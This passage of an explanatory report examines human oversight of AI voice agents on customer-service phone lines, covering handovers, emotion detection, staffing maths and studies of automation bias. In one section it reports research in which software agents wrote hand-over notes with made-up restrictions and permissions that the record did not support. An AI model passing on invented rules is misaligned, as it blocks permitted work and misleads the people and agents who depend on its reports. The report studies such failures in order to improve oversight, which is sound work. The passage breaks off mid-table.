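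The saving depends on her examining the case properly, and people who approve many requests tend to stop doing that. Kaptein and colleagues add that an approver may see only the last step. If a fraudster has already passed the identity check, the request looks valid to her. They also warn that a large number of agents can produce more requests than people can meaningfully review, and conclude that the important choices are when to ask for approval and what information to show.

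A reversal period costs nothing when the agent is right, but when the agent is wrong, the cost depends on whether someone notices before the period ends. Suppose undoing an action costs €10. If the agent is right 98 per cent of the time, a reversal period is cheaper than approval when someone catches at least 46 per cent of the errors in time. If the agent is right only 90 per cent of the time, someone would have to catch at least 86 per cent.

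People can easily miss an error on the phone, so a reversal period needs a written message such as "You asked us to end your contract on 30 June. Reply STOP to keep it." The period has to be long enough for the customer to read the message, and the reply has to work without the customer speaking to the voice agent again. A text doesn't protect a customer who has no mobile phone or whose number a fraudster has just changed.

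Some actions can't be reversed. Money sent by instant bank transfer may be gone within seconds, and restoring the electricity doesn't undo the harm of a night without a breathing machine. Such actions need a person's approval, or at least a delay before they take effect. But waiting can be more dangerous than acting. If a customer reports a stolen card, the bank's system should freeze it immediately, because a mistaken freeze is easy to lift. It should ask for approval only before cancelling or unfreezing the card.

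### Detecting emotion in the caller's voice

Companies can also buy software that estimates from a caller's voice whether they are angry or upset. Using it to trigger a handover seems humane, because an upset caller may need a person but be too upset to ask for one.

The first difficulty is accuracy. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* repeat the concern in the Act's preamble that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person does so inconsistently. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 callers a day are in distress, and that the software detects 70 of them but also flags 10 per cent of the others. It would send 260 calls a day to staff, 190 of them false alarms, and miss 30 callers in distress.

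A better detector would reduce these errors, but it would still measure the wrong thing in many calls. The caller who was refused a payment plan may be calm because the answer sounded reasonable. If anger gets people through faster, callers will also learn to shout, which puts polite callers at a disadvantage.

#### The Budapest Bank decision

In February 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, over software of this kind. Each night, the software analysed new recordings of customer calls, searching for keywords and guessing the customers' emotional state. It then listed customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied, and employees chose whom to ring back. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days. This account comes from the authority's own summary, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body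 of Europe's data protection authorities, republished in *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) adds that the software analysed silences, interruptions, speed, volume and tone, and that the investigation covered the period from May 2018 to September 2021. The bank also analysed its employees' voices to measure their performance.

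The authority found that the bank had told customers nothing about the analysis and had given them no way to object. The bank said it gave no notice because this would have made the introduction to calls too long, according to Lewis Silkin. The bank had identified a high risk to customers' rights in its own impact assessment, but the authority found no real measures to reduce it. The software was also bad at predicting emotions, according to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR* (2022). The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and to continue the rest of the analysis only if it complied with the GDPR. Liber and Bereczki (2025) report in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that a court later upheld the decision.

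CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI voice* notes that the authority did not declare AI analysis of customer calls unlawful in itself, but hinted that only informed and freely given consent could justify processing like the bank's. DLA Piper reports that the authority would accept assessments of people's emotions only in rare situations, such as some medical treatment.

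Lewis Silkin also reports that the authority treated the ranking as automated decision-making because it influenced the employees who made the final choice. The firm found this questionable. The later *SCHUFA* judgment gives the authority's view some support, but only where the person draws strongly on the software's result. The authority's summary doesn't list Article 22 among the provisions the bank breached. Being wrongly left off a callback list also seems a milder effect than being refused a loan.

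#### Employees and customers under the AI Act

The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as the voice, in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, the ban stops a call centre from using voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but not its customers'. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* attributes the difference to the power that employers and schools hold over people. That reasoning is sound for employees, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave out customers, because someone who phones a benefits office or owes money to an energy supplier isn't free to walk away either.

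Software that does this to customers is still high-risk. Guidance from the European Commission includes a nearly identical use, a call centre that analyses tone, pitch and volume to decide when to route an angry customer to a person. If a supplier adds an emotion trigger to a line that only explains bills, it could therefore face all the high-risk duties from December 2027.

McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, whether it runs during the call or afterwards. A spoken announcement is enough, and the sentence that Budapest Bank thought too long would take about five seconds to say. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

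A handover creates a further problem because it adds an employee's voice to the call. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that the Commission's guidelines cover such mixed cases only briefly, asking companies to ensure that they track no employees and have sufficient safeguards. The simplest solution is to switch off the analysis when the employee answers.

Software that infers emotion from a transcript alone uses no biometric data, so it falls outside both the ban and this high-risk category, a gap that EUobserver criticises. The GDPR still applies, and Budapest Bank's software also searched for keywords. But for a supplier that wants to help callers in difficulty, acting on "I can't afford to heat the flat" is more defensible than acting on a tremor in the voice, because the caller chose to say it and an employee can check the words.

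### Which triggers catch the wrong refusal

Most of these triggers would miss the mistake in the payment-plan call.

| Trigger | What the system detects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The recogniser gives "nine hundred" a high score | No handover |
| Repeated failure | Every step works the first time | No handover |
| Subject matter | The agent is about to refuse the plan | Handover |
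| Action that is hard to undo | The supplier can reverse a refusal later | No handover |
| Emotion in the voice | The caller sounds calm | No handover |

Reading back the income whatever the score would probably have caught the error more easily. But some callers say "yes" without listening closely, so a refusal should still trigger a handover on its own.

The threshold rule shows why refusals should be handled differently from grants. Suppose that 1,000 callers ask for a plan, that 900 of them qualify, and that the agent gets 5 per cent of cases wrong in each direction. It wrongly refuses 45 callers and correctly refuses 95. The agent is right 95 per cent of the time overall, but only 68 per cent of its refusals are right. That is below even the 0.80 threshold that applies when a wrong refusal costs only €40. Of its 860 grants, more than 99 per cent are right. The supplier should therefore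 let the agent grant plans alone and pass the 140 refusals to staff. With the earlier values, this costs €1,120, including employees' mistakes, compared with €1,800 for letting the refusals stand. Sending all 1,000 requests to staff would cost €8,000.

The result depends on how many callers qualify. If only 300 of the 1,000 did, 98 per cent of the refusals would be right, and the threshold rule would leave refusals with the agent even if each error cost €600. Approval would still be worthwhile at that cost, because an employee who checks each refusal before it takes effect would reduce the expected cost from about €13 to less than €7, provided that she finds out what the caller actually earns.

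The agent can start the handover before it refuses anything: "I can't approve this plan myself, so I'm passing you to a colleague who can look at it with you." The caller then reaches a person before any refusal takes effect, even if they don't suspect a mistake.

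## Transferring the call and having enough staff

When the voice agent says it is passing the caller to a colleague, the phone system still has to find a colleague who can approve a payment plan, show that person what has happened so far, and keep the caller on the line until the colleague is free.

### Finding someone with the right powers

Voice systems can help callers reach the right team. Horton (2026), in *DVLA’s AI-powered contact centre transformation*, reports that when the UK's driver licensing agency replaced a keypad menu with a voice system, callers spent half as long navigating its phone line and routing became more accurate. The agency takes around 900,000 calls a month.

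But some people on the right team may not be able to help. In the payment-plan call, which is about billing, perhaps only a third of the billing staff are allowed to grant a plan. The supplier needs a current list of what each person is authorized to decide, and the phone system should route the call to someone who can decide the open request. If nobody with that authority is on shift, the agent should say so and book a callback.

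Sending callers to the wrong person may soon carry a legal risk in California. AB 1609 would require companies to make a good-faith effort to keep each hold under 15 minutes and all holds together under an hour. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) includes "escalation queues" in that total, so transferring a caller to another department wouldn't reset it.

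### What should travel with the call

Repeating an identity check is slow. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) examined recorded calls to the country's tax agency. Checks based on personal questions took five minutes on average and sometimes more than 30, while sending a code to the caller's phone took two minutes. Some products can pass on a completed check. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* describes one from the software company Genesys, whose virtual agent verifies the caller and passes the full history to a person.

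The employee needs to know how the caller passed the identity check. A note such as "Code sent to registered mobile, 10:42" lets her judge whether the check is strong enough for a refund to a new bank account, while "verified" alone does not. If the check failed because the speech recogniser couldn't match a surname, she should see that too and try another method.

She also needs the transcript and recording while the caller is still on the line, ideally with a button that plays the part where the caller stated the income. The request should appear as "awaiting decision", along with anything the agent has already done. Once she takes over, the agent must stop acting on the request, because otherwise they might both take the same payment.

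The agent can tell the caller: "I'm putting you through to someone who can decide about your plan. The wait is about six minutes. Nothing has been refused, and if we get cut off, we'll ring you back on this number." New York City's proposed rule would require an estimated waiting time. Some callers will hang up when they hear the estimate, but it lets callers choose a callback at the start instead of after waiting 20 minutes.

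| | Blind transfer | Transfer with context | Booked callback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the employee receives | A ringing phone | Identity check, open request, transcript and recording | The same, with time to listen before she rings |
| What the caller does | Starts again from the beginning | Waits, then confirms the important figures | Hangs up and answers at the agreed time |
| What can go wrong | The caller gives up or reaches the wrong team | A mistake in the notes looks like an established fact | Nobody rings, or the caller misses the call |
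| Where it fits | Emergencies, or when the data link has failed | Most requests the agent would refuse | Long queues, nights and complicated cases |

### How a summary carries the first mistake forward

An employee with a caller on the line has little time to read a transcript, so a language model may write her a summary. For the payment-plan call, it could read: "Customer requests eight instalments of €80. Income €900. Does not qualify." This matches the transcript, but the caller said "nineteen hundred". The model receives only the transcript, so it cannot correct the recogniser's mistake, which now looks like a fact about the customer.

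Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, use "viewpoint distortion" to describe a summary presenting a speaker's claim as fact. Their annotators found it in 20.8 per cent of 192 machine-written summaries, and 29.7 per cent of the summaries left out at least one turn of the conversation, most often from the middle. The conversations were text chats with an AI assistant, and the summaries came from Llama 3.3, a model that is now old. Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025), in *FECT*, judged 65 of 410 machine-written claims about synthetic contact-centre conversations not factual. They work for a vendor, Cresta, and excluded claims on which their annotators couldn't agree.

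Both studies compared the summaries with the text of the conversation, so neither would have counted "Income €900" as a mistake. On a phone line, the speech recogniser's errors add to the summary errors these studies measured.

Mistakes also occur where the stakes are much higher than a payment plan. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that 9 per cent of the asylum interview summaries in a UK government trial were so inaccurate or incomplete that they had to be excluded.

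A summary can even contain an invented rule. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied the notes that software agents write for the next agent on a task. With two open models, 1.2 and 2.4 per cent of the notes contained a restriction that the record didn't support, and 0.1 and 1.3 per cent contained an unsupported permission. The tasks were synthetic, and AI readers confirmed the errors. In the development tests, most of the invented restrictions appeared after the agent itself had reasoned that an action needed approval. In a phone service, a summary might wrongly state "plan requires payslips", and a new employee could easily believe it. Chu reduced the problem by replacing a vague instruction, "Some actions need approval", with one explaining where requirements come from.

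The supplier can limit the damage by keeping the decisive figures out of the summary. The employee's screen could show "Software heard: nine hundred" beside the audio. She could then ask an open question, "What do you take home each month?", before mentioning any number.

### Callbacks that actually happen

The US Social Security Administration relies heavily on callbacks. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025) reports that 23.8 million callers received one in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with 9.3 million who stayed on the line and reached an employee. In September 2025, the best month, callbacks took 62 minutes on average, and callers who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes. But the agency's headline figure for that month was seven minutes, because it counted everyone who accepted the first offer of a callback as waiting zero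 minutes.

The agency didn't tell callers how long they would wait for a callback, and at the end of each day it cancelled any callbacks staff hadn't made. About 25 million calls went without service that year because of these cancellations or because callers hung up, missed the callback or found every line full.

In June 2026, the Social Security Administration's commissioner told Congress that the average wait had fallen below five minutes, but lawmakers and advocacy groups questioned the figure, according to The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* If callbacks are still counted as zero-minute waits, the average is a poor measure of how long people wait to speak to someone.

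A callback about an open decision should have a specific time and an employee responsible for it. If nobody makes the call, it should carry over to the next day. If the caller doesn't answer, the supplier should try again and then send a message with a direct number, but should never issue a refusal because of a missed call.

### At night and during outages

If the caller rings at 11 p.m., the voice agent can still grant a plan that meets the rule. If the plan appears to fail the rule, the agent should leave the request open and book a callback. The supplier should not add a late fee or take any step towards disconnection until an employee has decided. At 8 per cent annual interest, a day's delay on €640 costs the supplier about 14 cents. The supplier can allow only one freeze per request, in case some people ring every night to put off paying.

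Freezing an adverse decision works best when the caller already receives the payment or service at stake. If an automated decision on Friday evening would end someone's housing benefit, the council can keep paying until Monday. Freezing a refusal doesn't help a new applicant who has no money for food, so the council needs someone on duty who can authorise an emergency payment. Services that handle calls about gas leaks or stolen cards also need staff around the clock.

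The right response to an outage depends on which part of the service has failed. If the voice agent is down, a short keypad menu can identify emergencies and offer other callers a callback. If the staff's account system is down, employees can talk to callers but can't correct anything, so the agent should stop refusing requests, even if it can still take meter readings. If the agent is running but has become unreliable, for example because an update made it worse at recognizing spoken numbers, the supplier should stop new refusals and also suspend those the agent has issued since the update.

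AB 1609 may excuse some delays during an outage. The June 2026 version of the bill exempted companies that couldn't comply because of unforeseen circumstances beyond their reasonable control. But a voice agent's breakdown is hard to call unforeseen, since all software breaks down at some point.

### How many staff a promise requires

Contact centres usually plan their staffing with the Erlang C formula from queueing theory. Robbins's *Evaluating the Performance of the Erlang Models for Call Centers* sets out the formula and its assumptions. It assumes that calls arrive at random around a steady, known average, that all employees work at the same average speed, that call lengths follow an exponential distribution, and that callers wait their turn without hanging up.

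Suppose the voice agent hands over 120 calls an hour and each takes an employee eight minutes.

- *λ* is the average number of handovers per minute, here 2.
- *s* is the average length of a call, here 8 minutes.
- *R* = *λs* is the load, the average number of staff busy at once. Here it is 16.
- *N* is the number of staff on the phones.
- *C* is the probability that a caller has to wait at all.
- *T* is the waiting time of interest, such as 15 minutes.

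*N* has to be larger than *R*. With exactly 16 staff, the queue would grow without limit, because every quiet spell leaves idle minutes that nobody can use later. For larger *N*,

*C* = *A* / (*A* + *B*),

where *A* = (*R*ᴺ/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *R*) and *B* = 1 + *R* + *R*²/2! + … + *R*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)!. The share of callers who wait longer than *T* is then

*C* × exp(−(*N* − *R*)*T*/*s*).

With 18 staff, *A* is about 6.64 million and *B* about 5.86 million, so *C* is 0.531. For a wait of 15 minutes, the second factor is exp(−2 × 15/8), or 0.0235. Multiplying this by *C* gives 0.0125, so about 1.2 per cent of callers wait longer than 15 minutes. The other rows use the same steps.

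| Handovers per hour | Staff | Wait at all | Over 3 minutes | Over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 17 | 74% | 51% | 11% |
| 120 | 18 | 53% | 25% | 1.2% |
| 120 | 20 | 26% | 5.7% | under 0.1% |
| 120 | 21 | 17% | 2.6% | under 0.1% |
| 132 | 18 | 89% | 77% | 42% |
| 132 | 21 | 34% | 9.5% | under 0.1% |

Adding an 18th employee cuts the share of very long waits from 11 per cent to about 1 per cent. To answer 95 per cent of calls within three minutes, as Spain requires, the supplier needs 21 staff, because 20 just miss the target. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected that fixed answer times would force companies to employ more people, which is true in this example. The 21 employees are on calls only 76 per cent of the time, which may look wasteful to a manager.

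The extra staff prevent long waits when demand rises by 10 per cent. With 18 staff, the share of callers waiting over 15 minutes rises from 1.2 to 42 per cent. With 21, the supplier misses the Spanish target, but almost nobody waits that long. Forecast errors of this size are fairly common. Robbins cites a comparison of forecasts with actual calls in which the average error exceeded 10 per cent in 8 of 11 call-centre projects.

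How long callers wait also depends on what each employee is allowed to do. Suppose only nine of the 18 employees may change payment plans, so the staff work as two separate teams of nine, each taking half of the 120 calls. The share of callers waiting over 15 minutes rises from 1.2 to 10 per cent, because one team can be idle while callers queue for the other. Training everyone to correct an income figure and apply the rule again would shorten the wait without adding staff.

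#### If callers hang up

The 42 per cent is a long-run figure, and a rise in demand that lasts only an hour or two would do less harm. It also applies only if no caller hangs up. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2005), in *The Palm/Erlang-A Queue, with Applications to Call Centers*, analyse a version of the model in which callers have limited patience. In one of their examples, 3.1 per cent of callers hang up, and the average wait is 3.7 seconds, compared with 20.8 seconds if no one hung up, because callers leave when the queue is longest.

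If the supplier's callers are willing to wait eight minutes on average, that model predicts that about six an hour hang up in normal conditions with 18 staff, and about 11 after the 10 per cent rise. The average wait is then only 40 seconds, so the supplier's report looks excellent while nearly twice as many people give up. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn point out that if a company measures waits only for callers who get through, its best strategy would be to answer the newest caller first.

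Many callers who hang up will ring again, which brings back some of the demand that a model with hang-ups removes. Robbins found that this model often makes performance look better than it is, while Erlang C tends to make it look worse. It seems right to plan as if all callers who are entitled to speak to a person will wait.

### When the voice agent causes the queue

A small decline in the voice agent's performance can produce the 10 per cent rise. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 calls an hour and normally hands over 12 per cent of them. If an update raises that to 13.2 per cent, staff receive 132 calls an hour instead of 120. The agent still handles almost 87 per cent of calls alone, so a manager looking at that figure might not notice anything wrong.

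If staff can't rely on the agent's identity checks and have to spend five minutes repeating them, each call takes 13 minutes instead of eight. The load rises from 16 to 26, which is more than even 21 employees can handle. Faults in other automated services also lead people to call. In the Canadian audit's sample of calls about individual taxes and benefits, 45 per cent of the questions about people's own accounts were about problems with the tax agency's online portal.

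A breakdown also leaves a backlog. Suppose a fault sends 200 extra callers to staff. The 18 employees can complete 135 calls an hour, only 15 more than normally arrive, so clearing the backlog takes over 13 hours. With 21 employees, it takes a little more than five hours.

When staff can't keep up with calls, a supplier would do better to postpone tariff advice, offer callbacks and leave possible refusals open until they catch up than to make people harder to reach. If it transferred fewer calls to staff, the agent would keep more calls that it is likely to get wrong. Canada's tax agency, under similar pressure, reintroduced what it called call deflection in autumn 2024, sending callers to the automated service without offering them a person. It did this to 8.6 million calls in the 2024–25 fiscal year.

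### What happened when organisations cut staff

The same audit by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada gives six years of figures on staffing and waiting. In 2022–23, the tax agency had 7,782 contact-centre agents and answered 70 per cent of calls within 15 minutes. In 2024–25, it had 4,547 agents and answered 18 per cent within that time. In that last year, the number of agents fell by 22 per cent, calls received rose by 30 per cent, and callers abandoned 7.6 million of 32.2 million calls. Staffing was not the only factor, since in 2019–20, when calls were shorter, the agency answered 43 per cent within 15 minutes with only 3,517 agents. Ministers responded with a 100-day plan that included more call-centre capacity, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *The Minister of Finance and National Revenue and the Secretary of State* (2025).

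The US agency had lost 13 per cent of its phone staff by June 2025. In July it began assigning about 1,000 local office employees a day to the national line, and the headline wait fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 within a month. The agency was also automating many more calls than the year before, so the extra staff may not account for the whole drop. The reassigned employees couldn't serve visitors in their own offices while they answered phones, and the inspector general didn't examine whether waits grew there.

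The Commonwealth Bank of Australia is the clearest case of a company restoring human staff on a phone line. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*. The Finance Sector Union disputed this in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, saying that calls were increasing and that team leaders had to answer phones. The bank reversed the cuts in August. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", which doesn't settle whether calls had risen or fallen.

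The bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week looks too small to justify the cuts. If each call took eight minutes, as in the example above, the reduction would save 267 hours a week, roughly the working time of eight people. The bot may have saved other work, and the bank's calls may be longer, but they would have to last more than 40 minutes each to fill the week of 45 full-time employees.

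Klarna, a Swedish payments company, resumed hiring customer service staff in 2025 after its chief executive admitted that it had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. The company still uses AI for routine questions.

Only 20 per cent of the 321 customer service leaders surveyed by the research firm Gartner in October 2025 had reduced staff because of AI, according to IT-Online's *Customer service jobs lost to AI are coming back* (2026). Gartner predicts that half the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire for similar work by 2027. It also expects that demand for human service could surge as customers exercise their right to opt out of AI, Modern Retail's *Customer-service phone lines are getting a second look thanks to AI fatigue* reports. These are forecasts, but a supplier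 about to introduce a voice agent could allow for them by keeping its staff through at least one winter of high bills before deciding how many to cut.

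## What the person needs in order to change the outcome

An employee who takes over the payment-plan call may be unable to edit the recorded income, may see only the transcript, or may have only two minutes before the next caller. In each case, the supplier's records will show that a person handled the call, but whether she can correct the mistake depends on conditions the supplier set beforehand.

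### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what oversight is for, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer can do this only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what would prevent it.
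- *Self-control*: she can decide what to do and follow it through, which someone exhausted or distracted often can't.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the people affected.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and the paper does not specify how much of each is enough. Two data protection authorities have added some practical detail. The EDPS adopted the four conditions in its 2025 report but replaced self-control with "agency", meaning that the overseer can override the system when appropriate. In May 2026 it published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which EU institutions can use to assess themselves but which is not a test of legal compliance. The Dutch authority, the AP, asked when a person's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025),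 sets out much the same requirements.

| Condition | What the authorities look for | On the supplier's phone line |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The task description says that staff may override the system (EDPS) | She can correct the income and decide again |
| Epistemic access | Staff can get information the algorithm didn't have (AP) | She has the recording as well as the transcript, and can ask the caller |
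| Self-control | A maximum workload, and no other tasks during a review (EDPS) | She has enough minutes for the case and no chat window open beside it |
| Fitting intentions | No negative consequences for going against the algorithm (AP) | Overturning a refusal doesn't count against her |

### Permission to override

Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button, which only seem to give the overseer influence. On the supplier's screen, a pseudo-option might be a box labelled "I disagree with this result" whose contents nobody reads before the refusal goes out. Staff can also have a formal power that they don't know how to use. The AP describes a manager who sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never learned how to change the entry.

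A choice between "confirm" and "reverse" may also be too narrow. Suppose another caller earns €1,300 a month, so the limit is €65. Eight instalments of €80 would break the rule, but ten of €64 would comply. An employee who can only confirm or reverse the refusal has to either send the caller away or break the rule, even though the ten-instalment plan is allowed.

The supplier can let all staff who take these calls correct facts, apply the rule again and change the number of instalments, and leave exceptions to the 5 per cent limit to a specialist. Any of those staff could then help the caller with €1,900 a month, who needs a correct figure rather than an exception.

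### The recording, and what the screen shows first

The employee needs the recording to discover that the system misheard the caller's income, but she rarely needs all of it. The EDPS checklist recommends hiding sensitive data that a review doesn't require. If the caller talked about cancer treatment earlier in the call, for example, the review screen can include only the passage about income.

The order in which the employee sees information also matters. Sterz and colleagues and the AP both warn of anchoring, in which people judge a case in light of whatever they saw first. An employee who reads "does not qualify" and then asks about income is likely to hear the answer as a customer disputing a result. If the screen shows the refusal only after she has entered the figure, she hears just a number. Sterz and colleagues note that people like a system less when it makes them think for themselves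 first, and the extra half-minute will be unpopular on a busy line.

Showing her the reasons for a decision can hinder her. The EDPS report describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when software gave them a wrong recommendation with a limited, easily understood explanation. "Income €900, limit €45, instalment €80" is that kind of explanation. The arithmetic is correct, and nothing in it would make her suspicious. The explanation helps her only if the audio is provided with it.

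### Time and attention

The AP says that the time a review needs depends on the decision. The supplier can time staff on real cases and then check whether its targets allow enough time. An employee who works seven hours and is on calls for 76 per cent of them has about 319 minutes. At eight minutes a case, she can handle 40. If her manager expects 60, she has a little over five minutes for each and will probably skip the recording. The workload figure in the EDPS checklist is a maximum, whereas call-centre managers are more used to setting minimums.

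Attention also fades when errors are rare. If 98 per cent of the refusals that reach her are correct, she would see fewer than one wrong refusal on average in a day of 40 cases, and after a week with few errors she may stop looking for them. Airport security has the same problem. The EDPS describes software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells the screeners whether they spotted them. The AP suggests a similar method, which it calls mystery shopping. On a phone line, a test caller could state one income while the screen shows another. Two such calls per shift would give the supplier about 40 test results per employee each month without putting any real customer at risk.

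### No penalty for disagreeing

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category but rarely did. Their handbook told them that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer warning them not to correct results "because the Ministry will check it", according to research the AP cites. The EDPS adds that advisers had too much work and too little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

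In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and had the power to intervene. According to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review because their targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

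A supplier can create the same pressure without intending to. If staff have to write a justification only when they overturn a refusal, confirming it is always quicker. Sterz and colleagues point out that people may leave an output alone if they know overriding it means filing a report. The EDPS checklist still recommends recording and analysing all overrides, and the supplier needs those records to find faults in its agent. It could ask for one line of reasons whether staff confirm or overturn a refusal, and check as many confirmations as reversals. Staff would still answer for careless work, but disagreeing with the software would be no riskier for them than agreeing with it.

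### Do people follow the machine or ignore it?

Automation bias is the best-known worry about people who supervise software. The EDPS report cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. The radiologists were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of experience. But people also ignore good advice, and the best evidence from phone calls shows little sign that staff followed the machine.

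#### The Copenhagen emergency line

When someone's heart stops, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise it quickly and tell the caller how to begin resuscitation. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether software could help. The software analysed calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service from September 2018 to December 2019, estimating the likelihood of cardiac arrest every second. Each time it flagged a suspected arrest, the trial randomly determined whether the dispatcher, usually a nurse, saw an alert on the main screen.

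The trial randomised 5,242 calls but analysed only 654, because the rest were not cardiac arrests or were excluded for other reasons. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1 per cent) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent) without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups.

The software did better than the dispatchers on one measure, detecting 85.0 per cent of cardiac arrests across all 169,049 calls it processed, compared with their 77.5 per cent. The trial figures are higher because they cover only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised most of those anyway. In 22 calls, though, the dispatcher didn't recognise the arrest even with a correct alert on the screen.

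About four in five alerts were false, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* notes that the tool did not explain its alerts, so dispatchers had nothing specific to check. It would therefore be unfair to call them stubborn. The trial was also slightly smaller than planned, and its results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. The software is now old, and a newer system might raise fewer false alarms, but dispatchers would still need to know what to check. A supplier that warns its staff about a doubtful income should also tell them what to do about it, with a message such as "Possibly 1,900. Play the answer."

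#### Hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, examines whether people correct discrimination by AI. In 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task. One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI that left out gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

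Participants were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded an applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. Yet advice that people mostly disregard can evidently still tilt a large number of decisions, since participants who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men.

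The EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team, concluded from this experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That seems right when the overseers have their own preferences about the choice. A misheard income is a simpler problem, because nobody at the supplier prefers the wrong number. In follow-up interviews, however, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. An employee who believes that her company wants fewer payment plans may therefore hesitate over a doubtful case. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

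Participants in a University of Washington experiment agreed with the machine much more often, 90 per cent of the time according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that they picked three of five job candidates in each of four rounds, first alone and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions from a simulated AI. One likely reason for the gap between 55 and 90 per cent is that the four qualified candidates in the Washington experiment had equal credentials, so participants had little else to go on. An employee who sees only "monthly income: €900" on her screen is in the same position, and the recording would give her something to check the software's answer against.

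#### Approving what an agent is about to do

AI agents that carry out long tasks often stop and ask the user to approve the next step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that repeated requests cause "approval fatigue", and users stop reading what they approve. In one study it cites, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. The paper also warns that people who leave a task to software gradually lose the skill to judge it. It is a position paper that reviews other research, some of it based on users' own reports, and it contains no new experiment.

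The same could happen to staff who approve refusals all day, with the agent's summary taking the place of the plan. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses, rotation between tasks and practice without the system. Each week, the supplier could give every employee a few payment-plan requests that the agent hasn't handled. This would maintain her ability to do the job herself, and comparing her results with the agent's would show the supplier where the two disagree.

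#### What the agreement rate can't tell a supplier

The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. Whether 95 per cent is too high depends on how often the system is right. In the earlier example, 45 of the agent's 140 refusals were wrong. Staff who confirmed 95 per cent of the refusals would overturn only seven and miss at least 38 of the 45 mistakes. If 98 per cent of the refusals were correct, the same staff would overturn too many. A supplier therefore has to measure how many known errors its staff catch, which it can do with the test calls.

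### One transferred call or forty live ones

An employee who takes over a call deals with one caller and can ask questions, while a supervisor who monitors the voice agent watches dozens of calls and usually speaks to nobody. The two roles catch different mistakes, although suppliers may call both of them human oversight.

| | Employee with one transferred call | Supervisor of many live calls |
|---|---|---|
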